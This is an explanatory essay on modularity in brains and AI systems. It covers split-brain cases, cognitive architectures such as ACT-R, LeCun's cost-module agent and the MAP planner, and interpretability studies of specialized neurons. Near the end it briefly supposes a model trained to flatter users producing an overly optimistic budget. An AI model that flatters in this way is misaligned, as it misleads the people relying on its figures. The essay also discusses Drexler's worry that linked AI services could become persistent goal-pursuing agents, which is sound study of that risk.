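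Time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. All three patients were tested within three years of their surgery, while many patients in earlier work had much longer to learn to work around the cut.

A fourth patient, B.T., kept about a centimeter at the back of his corpus callosum because his surgeon had to stop early. Bekir and colleagues expected his hemispheres to share visual information but not information about touch. But six years after the operation, he located touches across his hands in 10 out of 10 trials and showed no disconnection on any other test. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues also found that activity in his two hemispheres was still widely synchronized.

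His brain may have rerouted its signals through the remaining fibers, but nobody tested him soon after surgery, so it is unknown whether he ever had the usual deficits. The remnant is also large in absolute terms, since even 4% of 250 million fibers would be 10 million. With those cautions, his case suggests that a fairly narrow channel can be enough for two specialized systems to work as one. By analogy, a narrow connection between two parts of an AI system may not be enough to keep them separate.

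### Plans without a unified self

Robert Kurzban, Clark Barrett's co-author on modularity, argues in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* that because the mind is made of modules, even a healthy one has no unified self that holds its beliefs and preferences. Modules have limited access to one another's information, so a person can hold contradictory beliefs without ever reconciling them. He compares the part of the mind that explains a person's behavior to a press secretary, who defends other people's decisions and may not know the real reasons for them.

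When T.J. tried to copy a pattern of colored blocks with her right hand, she could not even form a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then built five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. One reason to expect inconsistent beliefs, according to Barrett and Kurzban, is that natural selection shaped mental mechanisms for their effects on survival and reproduction, which true beliefs do not always improve.

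The best reply is that people carry out plans that last for years. Someone who trains for six years to become a doctor must choose studying over something more tempting thousands of times. If each day brought an independent 1% chance that a passing urge would end the plan for good, the chance of lasting six years would be 0.99²¹⁹⁰, or less than one in a billion. Many students do finish, so their choices cannot depend only on which module is most active that day.

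Kurzban could answer that deadlines, fees and parents keep the student on the plan. They help, but only if the student responds to them fairly consistently, and students often seek out such commitments because they want to finish. This shows that parts with conflicting beliefs and urges can still serve a stable goal, but not that there is a single inner self.

This requires a stored goal that keeps influencing the bids, which the camper lacked. Suppose the goal of becoming a doctor adds 3 to every bid for studying. A bid of 5 then becomes 8 and beats a bid of 7 for going to a party. The multiple-demand network may hold a model of this evening's task, but some part of the brain also has to retain the goal for six years. That part does not need to contain the whole plan or control everything else.

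### Conditions that are enough

A system of specialists will act as a unified agent if it compares incompatible actions on a fairly stable common scale, selects one of them, and gives each part the information about the others that it needs to act. To carry out long plans, the system also needs goals that last as long as the plans do. It can do all of this while holding some contradictory beliefs, as long as they do not keep reversing its choices.

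The parts of one agent don't need to have the same internal structure. The camper's wood gatherer could be a simple reflex and the cook a large neural network, and they would still work as one agent if their bids were comparable. Ruth, Tom and Eve have brains of the same general kind, but that does not make them one agent.

The conditions are also the same whether the parts grew together or came from different developers, so Drexler's concern that linked AI services could start to behave like an agent is reasonable. Developers could cause this by giving separately built services a shared record of events, a lasting objective and one system that scores their proposals and decides which to carry out.

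## Modular cognitive architectures built as single agents

Engineers have built agents from specialized modules since the 1980s, often using human psychology as a guide. Such a design, called a cognitive architecture, specifies which modules the system has and how they exchange information. Programmers then add the knowledge for a particular task. These systems are strong evidence that one agent can consist of many specialized modules. They differ in where they store the agent's goals, which determines what a developer can replace without changing those goals.

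### ACT-R, Soar and the common model

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar as a general problem solver in the early 1980s. Psychologists developed ACT-R to explain human thinking, and use it to predict, for example, how long people take to do a sum. The two designs grew more alike over the decades. *A Standard Model of the Mind* (Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, 2017) describes what Soar and ACT-R share with a third architecture, Sigma. Researchers now call this shared design the common model of cognition.

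The architecture has a perception module, a movement module and two long-term memories, one for facts and one for rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". The modules communicate through a working memory, which contains the current goal and whatever the agent is dealing with at the moment.

Suppose a delivery robot has the goal "reach 12 Mill Street" in its working memory and is approaching a crossing. One decision cycle, in the style of ACT-R, might go like this:

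1. Perception adds "the light ahead is red" to working memory.
2. The rule memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory. Two rules match. Both apply when the robot has a destination and the light ahead is red, but one says to stop and the other says to look for a different route.
3. Each rule has a utility, a number that reflects how well it has worked before. Stopping has a utility of 8 and looking for another route has 3, so the system selects stopping.
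4. The selected rule sends a command to the movement module, and the robot stops. The new situation starts the next cycle.

A cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought, so the agent makes about 20 of these choices per second. In the common model, plans come from many cycles in a row rather than from a separate planning module. The camper whose three specialists competed for control also planned this way, but in the common model a stored goal can keep the cycles working toward the same end.

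In the third step, Soar instead runs many rules at once to propose and compare possible actions, then commits to one. If the rules do not settle the choice, Soar creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse and works on that first.

ACT-R can also learn from the results. After a reward *R*, it changes a rule's utility *U* to

*U* + *α*(*R* − *U*),

where *α* is the learning rate. If looking for another route earns a reward of 10 and *α* is 0.2, its utility rises from 3 to 4.4. After enough such rewards, the robot will detour at red lights.

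The robot's goals are therefore stored in more than one place. A developer can send it to another address by changing one item in working memory. But that item has no effect without rules that use it, and the utilities determine how the robot trades speed against safety on the way. Replacing the rule memory could change what the robot pursues even if the address stayed the same.

Salatiello lists several things that engineers can do with modular systems, including replacing a module with an upgraded one and leaving out a module they do not need. A developer could replace a robot's camera with a better one without affecting the robot's goals, as long as the new perception module describes the scene in terms that the existing rules recognize.

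In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether the evidence for convergence is good enough. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom helped build the architectures they compared, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared history rather than a discovery about minds. That possibility matters for a theory of human thought but much less here, because even one working architecture shows that designers can make a single agent this way.

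According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, the old designs pioneered features that now underpin AI agents built on language models, such as hierarchical goals and memory of past episodes.

### Goals in a cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, specifies more definitely where an agent's goals are located. It proposes an agent with six modules, most of which would learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

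| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world |
| World model | Predicts which states would follow from possible actions |
| Cost | Scores states, with lower scores for better ones |
| Actor | Searches for actions that lead to low costs |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states and their costs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the current task |

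To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. The actor revises the sequence to lower the score, and the agent carries out the first action before planning again. In familiar situations, the agent can go straight from perception to action without planning.

The agent's goals are mainly in the cost module, which has two parts. Engineers write the first, the intrinsic cost, to cover basic concerns comparable to pain and hunger. Training cannot change it, because LeCun wanted to keep the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the agent can avoid bad outcomes beyond the end of its plan.

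The intrinsic cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum,

*C*(*s*) = *u*₁*C*₁(*s*) + *u*₂*C*₂(*s*) + …,

where each *C* measures one concern and the configurator sets the weights *u*. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in two ways. The route over a wet floor has a damage cost of 2 and a battery cost of 1. The dry route has no damage cost, but it is longer and has a battery cost of 5. If damage has a weight of 1 and battery use a weight of 0.2, the wet route costs 2.2 and the dry route costs 1, so the robot stays dry. If the configurator raises the battery weight to 1, the costs become 3 and 5 and the robot crosses the wet floor.

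The robot's priorities changed in this example even though its fixed concerns stayed the same. Anyone who wanted to guarantee its goals would therefore have to check the configurator as well as the cost module. A better world model, by contrast, would make the robot's predictions more accurate without changing its priorities.

Perception is harder to replace than that suggests, because the cost module can only score the states it receives. If a new perception module left out wetness, the damage cost of the wet route would fall to zero. The robot would then act as if getting wet did no damage, even though its cost module still contained the same penalty for it.

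LeCun and his colleagues have so far built mostly the perception and prediction parts. Their systems use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts images into lists of numbers and learns to predict those numbers rather than every pixel. This lets the system ignore details it could never predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) was the most complete test of the architecture as an agent. The researchers first trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements. They gave the robot a goal by showing it a picture of the desired result. The system compared the predicted results of many possible movements with the picture, using the model's internal representations of both. It chose the movements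 whose predicted result was closest, made the first one and planned again. The robot picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in labs that had not supplied any of the training data.

This supports LeCun's idea that an agent can plan with a learned world model. It does not test his account of goals, because the robot had no configurator and no lasting concerns of its own. People chose the goal picture, and for longer tasks they supplied several in order. The cost was the distance from the picture, so the goal also depended on the perception module. If the model's encoding did not distinguish a full cup from an empty one, either would count as success. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to continue work on world models.

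### A planner made of language models

Language models offer a quicker way to build such an agent, since one model can play every part. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) started from the observation that language models planning a route between rooms often went through doors that did not exist. Yet when asked about one of those doors separately, the models could often say correctly that it was not there. A later version, published in Nature Communications in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, concludes that the models can often perform the parts of planning but struggle to coordinate them toward a goal.

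The researchers' solution, the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), has six modules modeled on functions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The Monitor, for example, corresponds to the role of the anterior cingulate cortex in detecting conflicts. One of the tests was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. If the goal is to get three disks onto the last peg, MAP works roughly as follows:

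1. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal, such as getting the two smaller disks onto the middle peg.
2. The Actor proposes possible moves.
3. The Monitor rejects any move that breaks the rules and explains why, and the Actor tries again.
4. The Predictor describes the position that each permitted move would produce.
5. The Evaluator estimates how many moves would remain. MAP looks a couple of moves ahead and takes the most promising one.
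6. The Orchestrator checks whether the agent has reached the subgoal. If it has, MAP moves on to the final goal.

All six modules are the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, with different instructions and at most three examples each, so only their prompts make them functionally specialized.

On the three-disk puzzle, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 alone, and it never proposed an illegal move. It also solved some four-disk problems, though none of its examples had four disks. In mystery Blocksworld, a test where blocks and actions have misleading names, MAP solved 27.4% of problems, while GPT-4 solved 10.6% when its examples showed the reasoning step by step.

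MAP's success came partly from its separate roles, not just from calling GPT-4 many times. Mondal and colleagues also had several copies of the model debate the answer without separate roles, and this method did much worse on the Tower of Hanoi. When they removed the Monitor from MAP, 31% of its moves were illegal. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models plan much better without help, so the gains may be smaller now. MAP is also expensive to run because each decision takes many calls to the model.

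Only some of MAP's modules receive the user's goal. The TaskDecomposer and the Evaluator receive it, while the Actor and the Orchestrator work from the current goal or subgoal. The Monitor needs only the rules, and the Predictor needs only a position and a move. A developer could replace the Monitor or the Predictor with ordinary software that applies the puzzle's rules, and MAP's goal would stay the same.

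Replacing the Evaluator is riskier. Suppose a faulty new version counts the moves needed to reach the middle peg instead of the last one. MAP would build its tower on the middle peg, but the Orchestrator would still check for disks on the last peg. It would not report success, and MAP would probably keep moving disks until it reached its move limit. An agent whose goal is spread over several modules can fail like this whenever one copy of the goal differs from the others.

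The underlying model, however, was replaceable. Mondal and colleagues swapped GPT-4 for Llama3-70B, a smaller model from Meta, in every module. On the Tower of Hanoi, this version did worse than the original MAP but better than GPT-4 prompted with examples. The user set the puzzle's goal, so changing the model did not change it. A model with strong tendencies of its own might interpret the same instructions differently, but puzzles with such clear goals would not reveal this.

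### Experts trained to match brain networks

MAP's modules are separate calls to a complete model. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) instead builds modules into the model itself. It starts with small language models and copies every layer four times to make four experts per layer. A router sends each token to one expert in each layer.

The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network, the "logic" expert to the multiple-demand network, the "social" expert to the network that people use to think about other minds, and the "world" expert to the default mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. The match is loose because, in Duncan's account, the multiple-demand network coordinates work on tasks of every kind, while the logic expert specializes in subjects like math and the router does the coordinating.

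Since copies begin identical, the researchers had to make them different. They did this in three stages:

1. They collected 3,055 problems with worked solutions and had GPT-4o label each phrase as language, logic, social or world. Each expert then trained on the phrases with its label.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router, which learned to choose among them without the labels.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 examples of following instructions. Nothing in this stage required the experts to keep their specialties, but they largely did.

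Switching off the logic expert greatly lowered performance on math problems, while switching off the social expert slightly improved it. Switching off the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything. Unlike G.S., the model can't do math without language, because it receives problems and writes solutions as text.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also ran the tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. Comparing hard problems against easy ones picked out the logic expert. Comparing sentences against made-up words picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for thinking about other minds worked poorly, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples.

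The table compares the specialized model with two others that the researchers trained on the same data. The numbers in the model names are the approximate sizes, in billions of weights, of the models the researchers started from.

| | Ordinary model | Four experts, no planned specialties | Four brain-like experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, grade-school math (% correct) | 36.8 | 30.5 | 34.7 |
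| Llama 3B, grade-school math | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 1B, exam questions on many subjects | 29.7 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3B, exam questions on many subjects | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |

Splitting a model into experts lowered its scores, but giving the experts specialties recovered most of the loss in math. On exam questions, this worked for the smaller model but hardly at all for the larger one. The researchers have not tried the method on anything bigger. In the larger models, experts that shared the mechanism for retrieving information from earlier text failed to specialize, so each expert seems to need its own copy to stay distinct.

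The results show that a developer can train a model to divide its work in a planned way, but not that a model would divide its work this way without that training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with models that have no built-in brain-like experts.

The experts have specialties but are not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, because an expert processing a token can use all the earlier text, including text that other experts processed. For example, if a user mentions a divorce and then asks for help with a budget, the logic expert can still use that information about the divorce.

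None of the four experts is a goal module either. The model learned to predict text, and whatever goals it appears to have came from its training as a whole and from the user's request. Switching off the logic expert probably affects the model's abilities much more than its goals. The effect of switching off the social expert is less clear. Without it, the model's responses to personal problems were coherent but analytical, with little empathy. The change might have weakened the model's goal of comforting the user, in whatever sense it has one, or its ability to recognize that the user was upset. The replies alone are not enough to tell which.

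Removing an expert is also easier than replacing it, because a new expert would have to accept and produce the internal code that the other layers learned to use. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what adding more experts to a finished model would do.

### The same parts as an agent or as services

A tourist in Lisbon might use one AI service to translate menus, another to find routes and a third to check hotel bills for errors. Each has its own standard of success, and none receives her overall plan. She can replace the translator without affecting the other two, and replacing any of them doesn't change the goal of the trip, because only she holds it.

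MAP is close to this arrangement. Each module does a bounded job, and the modules communicate in human-readable text. A company could sell the Monitor as a service that checks puzzle moves for players. The six modules form an agent only because a short program gives them a shared goal and keeps calling them until they reach it. If they instead answered requests from six unrelated customers, they would be services in Drexler's sense, even with the same prompts.

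A set of modules can therefore be an agent even if engineers can test each module separately. Tests of MAP's Predictor could show that it predicts the next position accurately, but not which goal the agent will use those predictions to pursue. To find that out, engineers would have to examine the goal, the modules that receive it and the program that connects the modules.

MAP is still a limited agent. It takes a goal from a user, produces a plan and stops, so a larger system could use it as a single service. LeCun's proposed agent would have no natural stopping point, since a robot that charges its battery will need to charge it again. Its intrinsic costs would shape every task it took on, including tasks nobody had foreseen when engineers wrote those costs. Drexler's concern about agents that persistently pursue unbounded goals applies much more to LeCun's design than to MAP, although both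 consist of six specialized modules.

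## Specialization that emerges inside trained neural networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues had to label their training data to give each of their four experts a specialty. Parts of ordinary networks often specialize without such labels.

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained small networks on many simple laboratory tasks at once and found groups of neurons that were each active in only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained an image network to recognize both faces and objects, and it split into one sub-network for each. Han and colleagues, who describe both results, wanted to know whether large language models divide their reasoning in a similar way.

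### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Han and colleagues gave six language models, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights, 46 tasks from four domains, and linked each domain to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), which the researchers linked to the multiple-demand network. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

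Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, with the answers 101 and 102. The researchers used a method called attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer to the first problem would change if they replaced one neuron's activity with its activity on the second. The score for neuron *i* is

*attribution*ᵢ = (*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ′) × *g*ᵢ,

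where *z*ᵢ is its activity on 86 + 15 and *z*ᵢ′ is its activity on 86 + 16. The gradient *g*ᵢ measures how strongly a small increase in the neuron's activity would raise the model's preference for 101 over 102. The table uses invented numbers for three neurons.

| Neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
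| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Neuron A gets a high score because it responds to the difference between the problems and affects the answer. Neuron B responds to the difference but does not affect the answer. Neuron C affects the answer but is equally active on both problems, so it would score zero even if it were essential for every addition the model does.

The models have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million of these neurons, so replacing them one at a time would take too long. Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass through the network gives all the gradients for a problem. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1%, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

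### Overlap and ablation

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one of them. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks with these overlaps would share about 457 neurons and 117 neurons, respectively. Even tasks in the same domain therefore had, on average, fewer than a quarter of their top neurons in common. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups using only their overlaps, the groups closely matched the four domains.

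Unlike brain regions, which are in separate places, the specialized neurons for each of the four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Many language neurons were also in early layers.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a problem from a different task, replaced those neurons' activity with what it had been on the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

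| Domain of the ablated neurons | Points lost on other tasks in that domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The other results include clear double dissociations, such as between language and formal reasoning.

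Han and colleagues ablated a small set of language neurons, which help with particular choices of words and grammar, and this did little harm to reasoning. Switching off the language expert in the brain-inspired model hurt performance on nearly everything, but it was a much broader intervention, because an expert does much of the processing for every token it receives.

They also showed the effect in free writing by asking one model to compare a rubber band left in a hot car for several days with one kept at room temperature. For this demonstration, they set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero. When they did this to the language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Disabling the physical reasoning neurons instead left its sentences grammatical but its conclusions wrong.

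When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording or meaning, the groups matched the domains much less well. The overlap therefore seems unlikely to be fully explained by tasks in the same domain using similar words. They also tested GPT-2, a small older model that does well on the language tasks but fails at the reasoning ones. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on whether a model can solve the problems.

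### What the figures leave out

The loss of 25.9 points probably overstates what deleting the neurons would do, because activity from the other problem pushes the model toward the wrong answer, while deletion only removes information. In one of the six models, replacing the activity of formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting it to zero lowered them by only 6.2. Zeroing still caused larger losses within domains than across them, but the model kept most of its ability.

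The most important neurons for a task are much more specialized than the many others that contribute to it. Among the top 0.1% of neurons, overlap within domains is more than four times the overlap across them, but among the top 5% it is only 1.4 times as large. Ablating the top 5% in one model reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

Han and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately, and not the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens. They measured the neurons only at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that contributed at an earlier token could get a low score.

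The analysis of each model included only tasks on which it solved both problems in at least 60% of pairs, so the results provide little evidence about abilities that a model has only partly learned. The tasks also have short, definite answers, so the results do not show how a model organizes a long plan.

Finally, comparing two similar problems hides whatever the model does in the same way for both, as with neuron C. Two tasks can therefore have low overlap and still share much of their processing.

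### Mixed results from other methods

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the whole route that a task takes through a model by searching for circuits, small sets of connections that can do a task almost as well as the full model. Each circuit had to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from a problem with a different answer. This tests whether the circuit is enough to do the task, which ablation alone cannot show.

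The study covered ten tasks and five models with 2 billion to 8 billion weights. Half the tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The others tested what people use language for, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box contains an apple. The average circuit for a task contained between about 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections.

Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit passed through every feed-forward layer. When they excluded the connections that all the circuits shared, the circuits shrank by half or more. Two tasks can use different neurons in the same layer, so these results are consistent with those of Han and colleagues. But they show that specialized neurons can depend on pathways that nearly every task uses.

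The circuits were only weak evidence for a unified language system. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two language-form tasks and 0.11 between those for a language-form task and one of the other tasks. Hanna and colleagues also ran the circuit for one task on another task, where a score of 1 would mean that the circuit did as well as the whole model.

| Circuit and new task | Median score |
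|---|---|
| Both about language form | 0.11 |
| Both about the use of language | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Circuits worked better on tasks of their own kind, but they still recovered very little of the model's performance. Han and colleagues point out that the second group combines abilities that depend on different brain systems, so comparing only two groups could miss finer divisions.

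AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed their method from brain scanning. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences. When they set those units to zero, several models completed "The quick brown fox" with gibberish. When they zeroed randomly chosen units instead, the models usually still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

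The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models using contrasts designed to locate the multiple-demand network and the network for thinking about other minds. They looked for units whose removal hurt performance more than removing random units did. Only three models had such units for difficult math problems, and four had them for questions about false beliefs.

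Hanna and colleagues think even the language result might have another explanation. Some neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, so a method that selects for large differences in activity is likely to pick them. Just recording their activity less precisely can ruin a model's performance. The model may therefore have produced gibberish because AlKhamissi and colleagues had removed units it needs for everything.

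### Functions that share neurons but stay separate

All these methods look for particular neurons or connections, but a network can use the same neurons for two functions and still keep the functions separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity, each less strict than the one before:

- **Separate neurons:** each function has its own neurons.
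- **Rotated subspaces:** the functions share neurons, but they use perpendicular directions in the network's activity. A rotation can line those directions up with separate axes.
- **General linear subspaces:** the directions are not perpendicular, so separating them also requires stretching or skewing the activity.

A subspace is a set of directions in which the combined activity of many neurons can vary. With only two neurons, each state of the network is a point on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose a network needs a number *a* for one task and a number *b* for another, and its neurons have the activities

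*n*₁ = (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *n*₂ = (*a* + *b*)/√2.

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, then *n*₁ is about 1.41 and *n*₂ about 2.83. Later parts of the network can recover the numbers with *a* = (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*n*₂ − *n*₁)/√2. If a researcher sets *n*₁ to zero, both recovered numbers become 2, so the damage affects both tasks. Setting *n*₂ to zero instead also changes both numbers.

Now suppose the researcher first rotates the graph paper by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures *a* and the other measures *b*. She sets *a* to zero and rotates the paper back. The neurons then have activities of about −0.71 and 0.71, and the network still recovers *b* = 1 from them. She has removed one function completely without affecting the other, even though both functions use both neurons.

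If the network instead stores *n*₁ = *a* + *b* and *n*₂ = *b*, a rotation cannot separate *a* from *b*. Changing *a* moves the point horizontally, while changing *b* moves it diagonally, and a rotation cannot make those directions perpendicular. A general linear transformation can separate the two by calculating *a* as *n*₁ − *n*₂.

Saha and colleagues tested the three levels on networks of 256 neurons that learned 11 tasks similar to those Yang and colleagues had used. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. For each level, the researchers searched for the best way to separate the two tasks, then ablated one part at a time.

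The score was the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results counted as zero. Suppose one ablation lowers accuracy on its own task by 60 percentage points and on the other task by 10, while the second lowers accuracy on its own task by 55 points and on the other by 5. The score is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

The result depended on the function each neuron applied to its total input. Softplus outputs are near zero for strongly negative inputs and grow for positive ones. Tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1.

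| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Yang and colleagues had noticed that tanh networks lacked clear groups of specialized neurons. In the tanh network, ablating the most specialized neurons produced no dissociation, but the network's functions were fairly separate at the level of subspaces. A researcher who looked only at neurons would wrongly conclude that the two tasks were completely entangled.

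Saha and colleagues ran several checks because a flexible enough transformation might separate anything. In a related experiment on judging motion or color, their learned transformation scored 0.261, while equally flexible random transformations scored about 0.001. The method also failed to separate two tasks that share a computation, comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing them after a delay. The best score for that pair was 0.05 in the softplus network and zero in the tanh network.

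The motion and color experiment also shows that a monitor can read information from a direction in a network's activity that the network barely depends on. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by about 39 points on motion and less than 4 on color.

Saha and colleagues found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. In these models, however, they tested only whether each subspace grouped similar sentences together. They did not show that removing the grammar subspace would damage a model's grammar without harming its handling of meaning.

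Functions that occupy different subspaces of the same neurons' activity are easier to isolate in software than in a brain. A program can remove one direction from a network's activity at every step, but a stroke destroys tissue along with any functions that share it. Lesion studies could therefore miss this kind of modularity in a brain. Even in software, blocking a function this way does not produce a smaller part that engineers could extract, because the remaining functions still need the same neurons.

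### Specializing a whole model

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned three language models into specialists in six areas, including spatial, numerical and social thinking. They made some specialists by giving the model a written instruction and others by training it further. Then they tested how well each specialist's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories or reading.

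In all 18 combinations of model, method and set of brain scans, specialists ranked better than chance, on average, at predicting activity in the brain regions for their own subject. The result was statistically significant in 12 of the 18. Training models on unusual writing styles, such as pirate English, changed their activity more but did not produce the same match with brain regions.

The specialists were hardly better than the original model at predicting activity across the whole brain. Specialization mostly changed which regions each model predicted best. Sourati and colleagues note that an instruction worked about as well as further training, although it changes none of the weights. This suggests the models already represented these subjects in partly different ways. But the researchers changed each model as a whole and did not look for a separate part that handled its specialty, so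 their results provide little evidence about whether such a part exists.

### Why specialization arises

One explanation for specialization in brains is that it saves energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own neurons would reduce that use because fewer neurons would be active at once. Han and colleagues point out that training doesn't penalize a language model for having many active neurons, yet its neurons specialize anyway. Specialization can therefore arise without pressure to save energy, though that pressure may still have encouraged it in brains.

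Another explanation is the need to limit wiring. Long nerve fibers take a lot of resources to build and run, and if a function has its own neurons, other circuits that need it can connect to those alone. Salatiello describes simulations in which penalties for long or numerous connections produced modular networks. In work by Jacobs and Jordan in 1992, for example, a preference for short connections led networks to divide tasks into subtasks. But connecting distant neurons takes no extra resources in an ordinary language model, so the need to limit wiring cannot explain its specialization. It better explains why specialized neurons are grouped in patches in the brain but mixed together in the same layers in language models.

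Han and colleagues favor a third explanation, interference between tasks. Predicting a word near the end of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics, and the model has to keep these computations from corrupting one another. Interference can also happen during training, when an adjustment that improves one ability damages another.

A network can't be trained to do two tasks perfectly if they share a weight but need different values for it. Suppose the shared weight is *w*, the first task's error is (*w* − 1)², and the second's is (*w* + 1)². The first task needs a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. The total error is lowest at *w* = 0, where each task still has an error of 1. With separate weights, both errors could be zero. If both tasks needed a weight of 1, they could share it without increasing either error.

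Interference fits the evidence better than the other two explanations because it applies to both brains and language models. It also fits the finding that tasks that share a computation remain hard to separate. Salatiello suggests a related reason why training on many tasks might produce modules. In simulations of evolution, modular networks tend to arise when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems.

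The evidence for interference is still indirect, because Han and colleagues did not measure how much worse a model performs when it is prevented from specializing. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their divisions may partly reflect how people write about numbers, objects and one another. This makes their resemblance to brains less independent than if they had learned from other data.

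Interference also does not explain why functions should occupy separate neurons, since functions can share neurons without interfering if they use perpendicular directions. Saha and colleagues trained the softplus and tanh networks on the same tasks, but only the softplus network clearly used different neurons for different tasks. A likely reason is that a softplus neuron can stay almost silent during a task that does not need it, while a tanh neuron is silent only when its input is close to zero.

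If interference is the main cause of specialization, networks will tend to separate tasks that need different computations, not tasks that people want to keep apart for other reasons. For example, planning a surprise party and planning a burglary both involve predicting when someone will be out of the house, so training would put little pressure on a network to learn that skill separately for each.

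## Can an internal part be separated like an independent service?

Neural networks develop specialized parts on their own, but these parts can be very different from independent services. The table applies five tests of separability to a translation service and to a group of neurons that mostly does arithmetic.

| Test | Translation service | Arithmetic neurons inside a model |
|---|---|---|
| Known interface | It takes text and returns text | They take and return numbers in a code that developed during training |
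| Removal without wider damage | The user loses translation and nothing else | Other abilities may depend on the same neurons |
| Replacement | Another translator for the same languages will do | A substitute would have to use the same internal code |
| Control over information | It receives only the text that someone sends | Earlier layers can pass on anything in the conversation |
| No goals carried in from the rest | The user's wider plans do not affect the translation | The tendencies of the whole model may affect the result |

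A specialized part can still fail any of these tests. For example, neurons that help add up a household budget may also help with dates, and they pass their result to the next layer in a form that engineers could read only after studying the network. If training has given the whole model a tendency to flatter people, the same neurons may contribute to a total that is too optimistic.

Ordinary language models do best when the test is whether a part can be removed. Han and colleagues could disable the neurons most important to a task with little harm to tasks in other domains.

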